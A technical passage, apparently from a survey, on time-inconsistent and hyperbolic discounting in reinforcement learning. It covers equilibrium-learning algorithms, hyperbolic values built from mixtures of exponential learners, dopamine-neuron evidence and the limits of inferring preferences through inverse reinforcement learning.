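Cao and Wang test the algorithm on a line of six positions. The agent earns more the harder it pushes to the right, but incurs a penalty of 10,000 at either end of the line. The discount weights are the average of 0.85^t and 0.10^t, and λ is 2.5. The change between successive iterations shrinks roughly exponentially, as the theorem predicts under strong discounting, but the constants in the proof are far too large to guarantee this. The reward at the sixth position can vary by about 1,200 with the agent's action, which alone brings θ to more than 2,000. The algorithm can converge well outside the range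 the theorem covers.

### A two-period cycle

Under weak discounting, the same algorithm can fail in a problem with only two states. In Cao and Wang's example, an agent in a bad state chooses its probability a of escaping at each step and receives a penalty of 2 + 4a. After it escapes, it receives no further penalties. The discount weights are the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t, which is almost the same as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.99. The entropy weight λ is 0.01.

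Let x be the current self's value for still being in the bad state at the next step. Escaping is worthwhile if x is below −4. If later selves never try to escape, x is about −99, so the current self wants to escape immediately. If the next self is certain to escape, x is −6 × 0.5 = −3, so the current self prefers to let the next self escape instead. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would value the second case at −5.94 and would escape immediately in both cases.

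Starting from x = 0, the algorithm produces the following sequence:

| Iteration | Current x | Average probability of escaping | New x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0025 | −81.7 |
| 2 | −81.7 | 0.9999 | −3.04 |
| 3 | −3.04 | 0.010 | −50.6 |
| 4 | −50.6 | 0.9998 | −3.04 |
| 5 | −3.04 | 0.010 | −50.7 |

From then on, x alternates between about −50.7 and −3.04. The program switches between two policies, almost always escaping and almost never escaping. Each policy is a good response to the other but not to itself.

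An equilibrium exists between them, at x ≈ −3.998, where the agent is nearly indifferent and escapes with an average probability of about 0.49. Cao and Wang show that the algorithm cannot converge to this point, because a small error grows more than tenfold and changes sign at each iteration.

They describe this equilibrium as unique, but they show only that there is no other stationary one. Their definition also allows policies that depend on the date, and some of these are equilibria too. In one of them, the agent escapes with an average probability of about 0.92 on odd dates and 0.01 on even dates. The preferences and the entropy weight are therefore not enough to predict this agent's behaviour, unless we also assume that it ignores the date.

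Moving x only 3% of the way to its new value at each iteration would remove the cycle here, and x would settle at the stationary equilibrium after about 15 iterations. Learning algorithms with small step sizes already make gradual changes like this. But the right step size depends on how strongly the selves react to one another, which is not known in advance.

Giving the problem a last step would also remove the cycle. Without the entropy bonus, backward induction then has the agent escape when 5, 8, 11, ... steps remain after the current one, and wait at all other times. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of continuous-time problems with an entropy bonus. Policy iteration converges to an equilibrium at an exponential rate, even though policy improvement fails in general there too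 and it was not known in advance that an equilibrium value function existed. Cao and Wang point out that this result is for a finite horizon, and that their own example shows it need not extend to an infinite one.

### Using derivatives instead of stored values

Tables of values become impractical when the state consists of several continuous quantities, such as an investor's wealth and the prices of many assets. Ko and Huh avoid storing values by using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from control theory that involves the marginal value of the state, or how much a small change in the state would change future value. The method requires a differentiable simulator and has two stages.

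In the first stage, the program trains a neural network to choose actions. It simulates the future from many random dates and states, measures delay from each starting date, and adjusts the network to raise the average return. The resulting policy is a compromise between the selves and need not be an equilibrium. In the gym example with benefits of 31, buying and exercising is worth 1.33 to the first self and −0.5 to the self at the gym. If the program gave both selves equal weight, it would choose this plan, although the self at the gym would abandon it.

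The second stage corrects the action at each date and state where the agent has to act. The program simulates the future from that point under the first-stage policy, again counting delay from the current date. It differentiates each simulated return with respect to the starting state and averages the derivatives to estimate the state's marginal value. It chooses the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the marginal value of the action's effect on the state, with a further term if the action affects risk. With 256 simulations of 16 steps, this takes about 0.02 seconds on an ordinary processor.

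The main test of hyperbolic discounting is a version of Merton's problem, in which an investor continually decides how much to consume and how to invest the rest. Ko and Huh compare the results with a semi-analytic equilibrium calculated from a continuous-time form of the extended Bellman equations. One baseline is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without a model. Two others, PINN and BSVIE, fit neural networks to equations that describe the equilibrium. The last baseline uses only the first stage of Ko and Huh's method. The table gives the errors, averaged over ten runs.

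| Method | Consumption: mean error | Consumption: largest error | Investment: mean error | Investment: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.466 | 1.03 | 0.539 | 2.22 |
| First stage only | 0.232 | 0.785 | 0.312 | 1.11 |
| PINN | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.047 | 0.305 |
| BSVIE | 0.064 | 0.146 | 0.041 | 0.244 |
| Both stages | 0.0035 | 0.0061 | 0.00000006 | 0.000002 |

Ko and Huh describe the improvement as several orders of magnitude, which is true of investment, but the mean error in consumption is only about 18 times smaller than that of the best baseline. We also learn little about time inconsistency from the investment result. With the utility functions usually assumed in Merton's problem, the best share of wealth to put in each asset does not depend on the discount function, so consistent and inconsistent investors make the same choice.

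The consumption result may also come from an easy case. The second stage calculates the current self's best response to the first-stage policy, but in an equilibrium the current self must respond to what later selves will actually do. Ko and Huh's error bound therefore grows with the faults of the first-stage policy. With logarithmic utility, however, the current self's best consumption does not depend on what shares of wealth later selves consume, as long as those shares do not vary with wealth. One round of correction is then enough, however poor the first-stage policy was.

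Ko and Huh use logarithmic utility when they extend the test to as many as 100 assets, and the main test shows the same pattern. Between runs, the first stage's mean error in consumption has a standard deviation of 0.12, but the standard deviation of the final error is less than a billionth, so the quality of the first stage seems to make no difference. With logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated agents also consume the same share of their wealth, so a program that computed naive behaviour would do equally well.

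A third benchmark had a randomly fluctuating resource and a hyperbolic discount rate that varied with the date. The mean error was between 0.006 and 0.007 with both stages and at least 0.108 with only the first. A more demanding test would use a utility function for which the current self's best choice depends on how later selves behave. In Groneck and colleagues' three-period example with θ = 0.5, the naive and sophisticated agents' first saving rates differ by about 0.023, so an error of 0.0035 would be small enough to distinguish them.

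## Hyperbolic values built from many exponential ones

An equilibrium learner for a hyperbolic agent has to store a separate value for each delay from which some self may judge a state. Because a hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential curves, a program can instead run several ordinary learners, each with its own discount factor, and average their values. The number of stored values then grows with the number of learners rather than the length of the episode.

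### An average of exponential curves

We can write an exponential discount function as e^(−λt), where λ is the discount rate and γ = e^(−λ) is the discount factor. Suppose we average these functions over all positive rates and give each rate the weight (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which is an exponential distribution with mean k. The two exponentials combine into one:

∫ e^(−λt) (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt),

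where λ runs from 0 to infinity. With k = 1, this distribution makes all discount factors between 0 and 1 equally likely. We can therefore check the result by averaging the curves for γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Delay t | 1/(1 + t) | Average of five curves | Share of the average from γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.158 | 75% |
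| 10 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 92% |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.008 | over 99% |

An average of five exponential curves approximates hyperbolic discounting well at short delays but not at long ones. By a delay of 30, the four curves with smaller discount factors have almost vanished, and each further step multiplies the average by about 0.9, the largest discount factor. The same happens with any finite set of discount factors, because at long delays the average discounts exponentially with the largest of them.

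The identity also holds for values, because a value is a weighted sum of expected rewards. For a fixed policy, the average of the exponential Q-values is the hyperbolic Q-value.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs only two learners. Its weights are (1 − β) times those of an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about the immediate reward, plus β times those of an agent with γ = δ. The earlier learning rule that combined R(s, a) and Q(s, a) was such a mixture. Constant-horizon discounting is not an average of exponentials. In such an average, the ratio of each weight to the previous one never falls as the delay grows, whereas under constant-horizon discounting it drops from 1 to 0 at the horizon.

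### An unknown hazard rate

In 1998, Peter Sozou interpreted the identity in terms of uncertainty about risk. Suppose an agent discounts only because something, such as its own death, may end its rewards, and the risk per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is a constant λ. The chance that a reward at delay t will still be available is then e^(−λt). If the agent does not know λ and its belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance is 1/(1 + kt). Other beliefs produce other discount functions, such as (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt) for a uniform distribution between 0 and k.

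This seems to make hyperbolic discounting rational, but an agent that survives learns something about the risk. High hazard rates would probably have killed it by now, so it should think them less likely than before. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has survived to age s should multiply its original weight on each λ by e^(−λs). The new belief is again an exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + ks), and the weight on a reward t steps later becomes

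(1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)).

This is the first self's weight on that date, 1/(1 + k(s + t)), multiplied by a number that does not depend on t. The agent is therefore time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. In the dollar example with k = 1, the updating agent gives the 110 dollars a weight of 31/32 on day 30, so it values them at 106.56 dollars and waits, as it planned.

A time-inconsistent agent restarts the discount 1/(1 + kt) from t = 0 at every step. No constant environment justifies this. If the hazard rate stays the same, the agent should update its belief about the rate. If the environment draws a new rate at every step, the chance of surviving t steps is (1/(1 + k))^t, which is exponential discounting. Returning to the original belief makes sense only when a new episode begins with a new hazard rate.

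Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), distinguish two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". Sozou's model explains why someone might be more patient about two distant payoffs than about two near ones, but not why they would change their mind about the same two payoffs as these approach. Dasgupta and Maskin say the model predicts that the person instead becomes more resolved to wait. That is true if each payoff faces its own risk at the same unknown rate, because seeing both survive is extra evidence that the rate is low. If a single risk threatens both payoffs, as in the formula above, the preference does not change.

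Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush, whose fruit is worth 10 and should be ripe by day 10, or a blackberry bush, whose fruit is worth 15 and should be ripe by day 20. On any earlier day, there is a 4% chance that the fruit will ripen. Crows may strip either bush, at a rate of 0.1 per day. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the raspberries are initially worth 4.7 and the blackberries 5.6. If neither has ripened by day 9, the raspberries are worth 9.1 and the blackberries 7.8, so the bird switches to the raspberries. This reversal is not time inconsistency, because the bird has learned that neither fruit ripened early and it gains from switching.

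### Learning hyperbolic values

Most reinforcement learning programs use temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of a state towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Applying a hyperbolic discount at each transition does not work, because the total discount then depends on how many transitions the delay is divided into. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) compares an agent that waits in one state for ten time steps with an agent that passes through ten states for one step each. The delay is the same, but with k = 1 the first agent would multiply the later value by 1/11, or about 0.09, and the second by (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. With exponential discounting, both would multiply it by the same factor.

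Kurth-Nelson and Redish built an agent from many small learners, which they called µAgents, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each learned its own values, and all of them voted on the next action. The results were noisier with fewer learners, but qualitatively the same with as few as ten.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the agent with a procedure James Mazur developed for animals. The agent chose between a small reward after one delay and a larger reward after another, and the researchers adjusted one delay until the agent chose both equally often. If the larger reward is twice the smaller, a hyperbolic agent is indifferent when 1 + kD₂ = 2(1 + kD₁), where D₁ and D₂ are the delays of the smaller and larger rewards. Each extra second on D₁ therefore requires two extra seconds on D₂ to keep the agent indifferent. An exponential agent would require only one, whatever the sizes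 of the rewards. In the simulations, the slope of D₂ against D₁ at indifference matched the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a different solution in 2010, a temporal-difference rule that lets a single learner discount hyperbolically. If a single reward of size R has present value V, its value one step earlier is V/(1 + kV/R). The discount depends on V because a low value means that the reward is far away, where hyperbolic discounting is less steep. But a low value can also mean that the reward is small, so the rule has to account for the scale of the rewards. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, note that the rule needs two extra parameters to do this.

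Fedus and colleagues returned to parallel learners and combined them in one neural network. Most of the network is shared and turns a video game's screen into a description of the state. A small output layer for each discount factor then calculates Q-values from that description. To act hyperbolically, the program uses a weighted sum of these outputs that approximates the integral.

### Pathworld and Atari

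Fedus and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, and path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. In each episode the environment draws a hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die on the way. The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated values, including results from a test that drew the hazard rate from a uniform distribution with the same mean.

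| Discounting | Exponential distribution of hazard rates | Uniform distribution of hazard rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.235 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 | – |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 | – |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 | – |
| Best exponential | 0.566 | 0.266 |

The approximation is very accurate if k is right. The table only partly supports Fedus and colleagues' further conclusion that hyperbolic discounting is more reliable than exponential discounting when k is wrong. At k = 0.025 and k = 0.2, the hyperbolic agent's errors are larger than the best exponential agent's. With uniformly distributed hazard rates, the hyperbolic agent is only slightly better.

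More accurate values did not lead to a better choice, either. Paths 4 and 5 are tied for best, at 2.22, and an exponential agent with γ = 0.975 already chooses path 4. It mainly misjudges paths it would not take, such as path 10, which it values at 0.80 instead of 1.67. Pathworld also cannot test time inconsistency, because the agent makes only one decision per episode and has no later chance to revise it.

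The larger test used Atari video games. Fedus and colleagues added the extra outputs to Rainbow, a strong game-playing program. The resulting agent, Hyper-Rainbow, beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. But it differed from Rainbow both in acting on hyperbolic values and in learning to predict rewards with many discount factors. To separate these effects, they built Multi-Rainbow, which learned the same predictions but acted on the exponential values for a single discount factor. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and they found no significant difference.

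The improvement therefore seems to come from the extra predictions, called auxiliary tasks. They can help an agent even if it never uses them to choose an action, because they train the shared part of the network. A value for a single discount factor doesn't separate the size of a reward from its delay. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 9 after one step and a reward of 10 after two steps are both worth 8.1. With γ = 0.5 they are worth 4.5 and 2.5, so a network that has to predict values for both discount factors must distinguish the two situations.

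Across all 60 games in Fedus and colleagues' results, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. Some differences were very large. Rainbow scored about 11,800 in Seaquest and Multi-Rainbow about 65,000, while in Private Eye the score fell from about 21,600 to 900. Each score is an average of only three runs, so results for individual games are uncertain. The extra predictions also helped C51, a simpler program, in 9 of 10 games.

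The Atari experiment may provide little evidence about hyperbolic discounting. The settings listed for the multi-horizon agents are k = 0.01 and ten discount factors, none above 0.99. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same settings, leaving out the factors above 0.99 changes its weight on a reward t steps away, relative to an immediate reward, from 1/(1 + 0.01t) to about 0.99^t/(1 + 0.01t). At a delay of 100 steps, this is 0.18 instead of 0.5. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would use 0.37, so Hyper-Rainbow would be less patient than that agent. Each of Hyper-Rainbow's weights would also be between 0.98 and 0.99 times the previous one, so its discounting would be almost exponential.

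### Learning how to combine the values

With fixed weights, the agent has only one discount function. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) instead let the agent learn weights that may differ from state to state. Their agent uses ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 and stores its values in tables. It learned three gridworld tasks in succession, with 4,000 episodes each: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a large reward before it disappeared and then collecting smaller ones.

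In separate tests, the best single discount factor depended on the task. Its horizon, 1/(1 − γ), was 16 to 32 steps for scattered rewards and 128 steps for the disappearing reward. The adaptive program scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 on every task. In the third task it always reached the large reward, worth 36, but collected the rest less consistently, and in five runs it gave most weight to discount factors that did poorly on their own.

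Samiei and colleagues reset the program's exploration rate at each change of task and chose a suitable starting learning rate for each task, so the program did not have to detect the changes itself. They leave it to later work to compare their method with other ways of adapting the discount factor.

The discount factors in this program help it learn. They do not represent a preference for earlier rewards, because the error used to train the weights counts all future rewards in full.

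### Which kind of agent results

The identity holds only if all the learners evaluate the same policy. Whether the combined agent is naive, sophisticated or something else therefore depends on which future actions each learner assumes.

Suppose each learner evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest average value. If learning converges, every action the agent chooses is best for its current self, given what it will do later. Such a policy is sophisticated by Skalse and Abate's definition, for whatever discount function the mixture produces. As with other equilibrium learners, however, there is no general guarantee that learning will converge.

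In ordinary Q-learning, each learner instead assumes that it will choose all later actions itself. In the gym example with k = 1, a learner with γ above 0.533 expects to exercise after buying a membership, while a more impatient one expects to go home.

| What each learner assumes | Average value of buying | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual behaviour | −1 | go home |
| Its own best actions | 1.76 | buy |

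At the gym, both versions value exercising at −1 on average and go home. The second version's value of 1.76 is unattainable, since the best real plan, buying and exercising, is worth only 1. The value is too high because it combines the estimates of patient learners, who expect the benefits of exercising, with those of impatient learners, who expect to avoid the effort.

This agent is not naive in the usual sense either, because a naive agent has a plan that it could carry out. If the membership cost 2.5 instead of 1, buying and exercising would be worth −0.5 to the first self, so a naive agent would go home immediately. The mixture would still value buying at 0.26 and would buy the membership, even though no plan would make it worth the cost.

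Kurth-Nelson and Redish's learners update their values from the transitions the whole agent makes, so they evaluate its actual behaviour. The agent is only roughly sophisticated, because it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their values instead of always taking the best one. Samiei and colleagues also base values on the policy the agent actually follows, including its random exploration.

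It is less clear whether the agent of Fedus and colleagues has the fault shown in the table. They derive the identity for a fixed policy but say they train the outputs with standard Q-learning, without specifying which next action each output's update uses. If each update uses that output's own best action, as in standard Q-learning, the agent has the fault.

Cao and Wang describe the work of Alexander and Brown and of Fedus and colleagues as aiming mainly at optimal, or precommitment, policies. That may be the aim, but the Atari method of Fedus and colleagues does not generally produce such a policy, because an agent needs to know how much time has passed to follow one, and the method applies the same mixture at every step.

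We could build a resolute agent from the same parts by changing the mixture with age. At each step, the program would multiply each learner's weight by that learner's discount factor and then rescale the weights, which is the same calculation as updating a belief about the hazard rate. With the five discount factors in the first table, the learner with γ = 0.9 would have 92% of the weight after ten steps. The policy would then depend on the agent's age, so the learners would have to store values for each age as well.

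### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

Midbrain dopamine neurons fire in a way that resembles the temporal-difference learning error, which is the difference between a state's predicted value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Learning with a single exponential discount factor would not easily explain why animals' choices look hyperbolic. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that different neurons use different discount factors.

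In the first task, eight mice smelled one of four odours, each followed by water after a set delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, such as responding strongly enough to the odours. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay increased. Exponential curves fitted the responses of individual neurons better than hyperbolic curves did.

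The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For a neuron one standard deviation below the average (0.35), water 3.75 seconds away would be worth about 2% of its immediate value, compared with about 38% for a neuron one standard deviation above (0.77).

An earlier study concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues think this result was probably an artefact, because the study used responses to unexpected rewards as its measure for zero delay. These responses are typically large, which makes the discount curve look steeper at the start.

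In the second task, 13 mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received water at the end. Activity rose significantly towards the reward in 53 of 90 neurons and fell in 32. A model in which all neurons share one estimate of value but discount it differently can explain both patterns. The value rises as the reward approaches, but less steeply than a low discount factor implies, so a neuron with that factor signals a negative prediction error.

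Across the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor depends partly on the neuron and not just on the task. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) provides related evidence that dopamine signals in rats discount future rewards at different rates in different parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine.

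These results suggest that the brain has the components for a hyperbolic mixture, but they do not show that it uses them to make hyperbolic choices. The mice never had to choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. Masset and colleagues used licking before the water arrived as a measure of the animals' own discounting, and it did not correlate with the neurons' discount factors in either task. They leave open how the brain might reweight these neurons when circumstances change.

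## Inferring preferences from time-inconsistent behaviour

The models so far predict behaviour from an agent's rewards, discount function and type. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain the states an agent visited and the actions it took. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with work that economists have done since the 1980s on almost the same models. The largest published application they know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

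Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A robot that only has to imitate a person can use any reward function that produces the right behaviour, but a program that should help a person get what they value needs that person's actual reward function. If the person is time-inconsistent, their behaviour is consistent with more than one reward function.

### When bias looks like noise

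An IRL method that treats a systematic bias as softmax noise can infer the opposite of a person's real preference, for example that a daily smoker who wishes to quit prefers to keep smoking.

Take Alice, the naive agent from the earlier gridworld, who sets off for the vegetarian cafe and gives in to the donut shop on the way. Her rewards add up to 10 for the cafe and 0 for the donuts. Suppose we watch her beside the donut shop on ten evenings and she goes in on eight of them. Two models fit these choices equally well:

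| | No discounting | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher total reward | donuts | cafe, by 10 |
| Chance of donuts, choosing beside the shop | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of donuts, if she had to commit at her starting point | 80% | 0.2% |

In the first model, Alice visits the donut shop eight times because she likes donuts, and the other two choices are noise. In the second, when she is beside the shop, the donuts are worth 1.67 to her and the cafe 1.50, so a noise parameter of α = 8.3 gives the same 80% chance of choosing donuts. Observing more evenings at the same spot would make us surer of the 80%, but we would need to see Alice choose from further away to learn which model is right.

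### Inferring the agent along with its preferences

Evans and colleagues therefore infer the bias and the preferences together. They describe an agent θ by its utilities, its beliefs about the world, its discount parameter k, its noise parameter α and its type, which is non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The planner described earlier supplies the first factor on the right, the probability that such an agent would act as observed. The second factor, the prior, is uniform over all values within set limits. The program divides the continuous quantities into a grid and calculates the probability of every combination.

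The result is a joint distribution, so it also shows which explanations go together. Alice's path fits an agent that is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by too much. With k fixed at 1 and all the rewards given earlier unchanged except the cafe's delayed reward, that reward must lie between 14.25 and 20.83. Below this range she would have gone to the nearer donut shop from the start, and above it she would have walked past the second shop.

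False beliefs can also explain an agent's behaviour. Suppose Beth, who took the long way round to the cafe, passed a noodle shop that was closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The more confident she was that it was open, the more strongly her route suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them.

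In a third example, the same agent chooses the donut shop in two episodes and the cafe in one. The program still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because the agent takes Beth's detour in the cafe episode. An agent that liked donuts more would have no reason to take that route, while a time-inconsistent agent that preferred the cafe could have produced all three episodes. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of future choices vague.

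A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it rises if the prior gives less weight to very noisy agents.

### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no real diner whose preferences they could check, so they compared the program's inferences with those of people who saw the same paths.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, rating giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. But the researchers had supplied the explanations, taking the most common ones from a pilot study, and the earlier episodes had ruled out the simplest alternative, that the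 agent just liked donuts.

In the second experiment, people saw one path with no earlier episodes, did not know whether the agent was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. They gave 31 explanations for a version of Alice's path and 40 for a version of Beth's. The researchers sorted these into categories and compared them with the program's estimates of how well each kind of agent explained the path. The three best explanations were the same for people and the program, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency for both. A time-inconsistent agent takes Alice's path only if its utilities are finely balanced, as the range for the cafe's reward shows, so the path is unlikely even for such an agent.

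In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and said which restaurant they thought the agent preferred. The cafe was chosen by 27 of them, or 54%. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, which is wide enough to include an even split. But for 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% margin is about 14. The 54% is also hard to compare with the program's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. If each person had been 59% confident that the agent preferred the cafe, all 50 would have chosen it.

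The experiments show that people naturally give time inconsistency as an explanation, but they cannot establish whether the inferred preferences are correct, because the agents were invented and the human judges had no more access to the agents' true preferences than the program did. Evans and colleagues say later work should prioritise more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement.

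### What unlimited data leave open

A few short walks leave a lot of uncertainty about an agent's preferences. Skalse and Abate ask how much would remain if we knew the agent's exact probability of taking each action in every state, as well as its discount function, type and noise parameter.

Softmax probabilities reveal the differences between the values of actions in the same state:

log[π(a | s)/π(b | s)] = α[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

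They do not reveal the level of those values. If we subtract the same number Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, the agent behaves as before. For an exponential agent, we can write down the reward functions that have this effect. Take any function h of the state and replace the reward R(s, a) by

R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

This change is called potential shaping. It is harmless as long as the transitions and γ stay the same, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rawat and Rust point out that if the transitions change, reward functions that had produced identical behaviour can lead to different choices.

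Skalse and Abate define naive and sophisticated potential shaping as changes to the reward function that subtract some Φ(s) from the naive and sophisticated Q-functions, respectively. They prove that a naive softmax agent's behaviour determines its reward function exactly up to naive potential shaping, and that the corresponding result holds for a sophisticated agent. The altered rewards have no simple formula, since these Q-functions do not satisfy a Bellman equation, but a program can construct the rewards for any choice of Φ by working backwards from the end of the episode.

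The gym example shows how different the possible rewards can be. With k = 1, the two alternatives in the table produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the true rewards, one for a sophisticated agent and the other for a naive agent.

| | True rewards | Same behaviour if sophisticated | Same behaviour if naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −1 |
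| Later benefits | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Best plan without discounting | buy and exercise | go home | buy, then go home |

At the gym, exercising is worth 1 less than going home in every column, because −16 + 30/2 = −1. The sophisticated agent never expects to exercise, so any benefits of exercise make no difference at the start. The naive agent expects to exercise, which makes buying a membership worth 1 under the true rewards. An agent that gets nothing from exercise but enjoys buying memberships would assign buying the same value. A program designed to help this person could therefore use the same behaviour to justify encouraging them to exercise, telling them to stay at home or selling them more memberships.

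Skalse and Abate prove that an agent's behaviour under one discount function generally does not determine what it should do under another. The theorem applies to any environment in which the agent can influence its chance of reaching some state, provided the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For every reward function, there is then another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the new discount function. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives the next step a weight of 1/2, so the observed behaviour cannot in general determine the optimal policy for an exponential γ of 0.9 or 0.99. If the two functions differ only at longer delays, the theorem guarantees this ambiguity only in some environments.

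The change of discount function causes this, and the result also applies to two exponential agents with different values of γ. Inconsistent agents pose an additional problem, as the gym example shows. An exponential agent's behaviour at least reveals which plan is best by its own weights. The sophisticated agent's behaviour does not, because its first self would most like to buy and exercise under the true rewards but to go home under the alternative rewards.

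The results assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and that choices follow the softmax rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a resolute agent's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, but they do not determine exactly which reward functions fit it. An agent that always maximised would reveal less than a softmax agent, because its choices would show which action is better but not by how much.

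The theorems prove that other reward functions exist, but not that they are plausible. We can rule out both alternatives in the table if we already know that exercise has benefits, but we can't learn about those benefits from the behaviour itself.

### Assumptions and data that help

Economists face a harder version of the problem, because they usually don't know the discount function either. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* considers sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents who make a fixed number of choices. Even if we set the utility of one action to zero in every state, any values of β and δ will fit the agent's choices perfectly, given suitable utilities for the other actions. This includes β = 1, so the choices alone cannot show that the agent is present-biased.

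A common way to identify an agent's discount factor is to use an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some change affects the agent's future but not its current utility. For example, news that a price will rise next month changes what a shopper gains by stocking up today, but not today's price. How strongly the shopper reacts depends on how much the future matters to them. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that for an exponential agent, each such assumption gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. The equation can have several solutions, so it narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to one.

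Estimating β and δ takes at least two such equations, and in practice these separate the two parameters poorly. A choice between now and the next period depends only on the product βδ, which is easy to estimate. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the next three periods have weights of 0.665, 0.632 and 0.600. With β = 0.75 and δ = 0.887, the weights are 0.665, 0.590 and 0.523. The weights differ only at longer delays, where choices also depend on what later selves will do. The same paper therefore recommends using preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias, and suggests demand for commitment as evidence.

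In the gym example, the earlier offer of a contract that forces the agent to exercise would help a great deal in distinguishing the true rewards from the alternative ones. Without an extra fee, the sophisticated agent values a membership with this contract at 1 under the true rewards and at −1 − 1/2 = −1.5 under the alternative ones, so it would usually accept in the first case and refuse in the second.

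Deadlines also provide evidence about an agent's preferences. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, assumes that utilities stay the same from period to period while the time remaining gets shorter, so any change in the agent's choices must come from having less time left. With some further assumptions, including that certain pairs of actions bring equal utility, this determines β, δ and the utilities of a sophisticated agent. The method has to assume sophistication because the data do not show what the agent expects itself to choose later. Tsubota tests the method only on simulated data.

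Rawat and Rust list other helpful data for exponential agents. If we see the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions, we can determine its rewards up to a constant. Observing people who share a reward function but have different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors. Knowing the reward of one action in every state, such as leaving a shop without buying anything, also helps, but a wrong guess distorts all the other estimates.

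### Recovering the discount function

Experimenters often control the rewards and want to learn how people discount them. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, developed a method for this task in continuous time. They interpret the discount function S(t) as the probability that the task is still running at time t. Their hyperbolic form is

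S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a),

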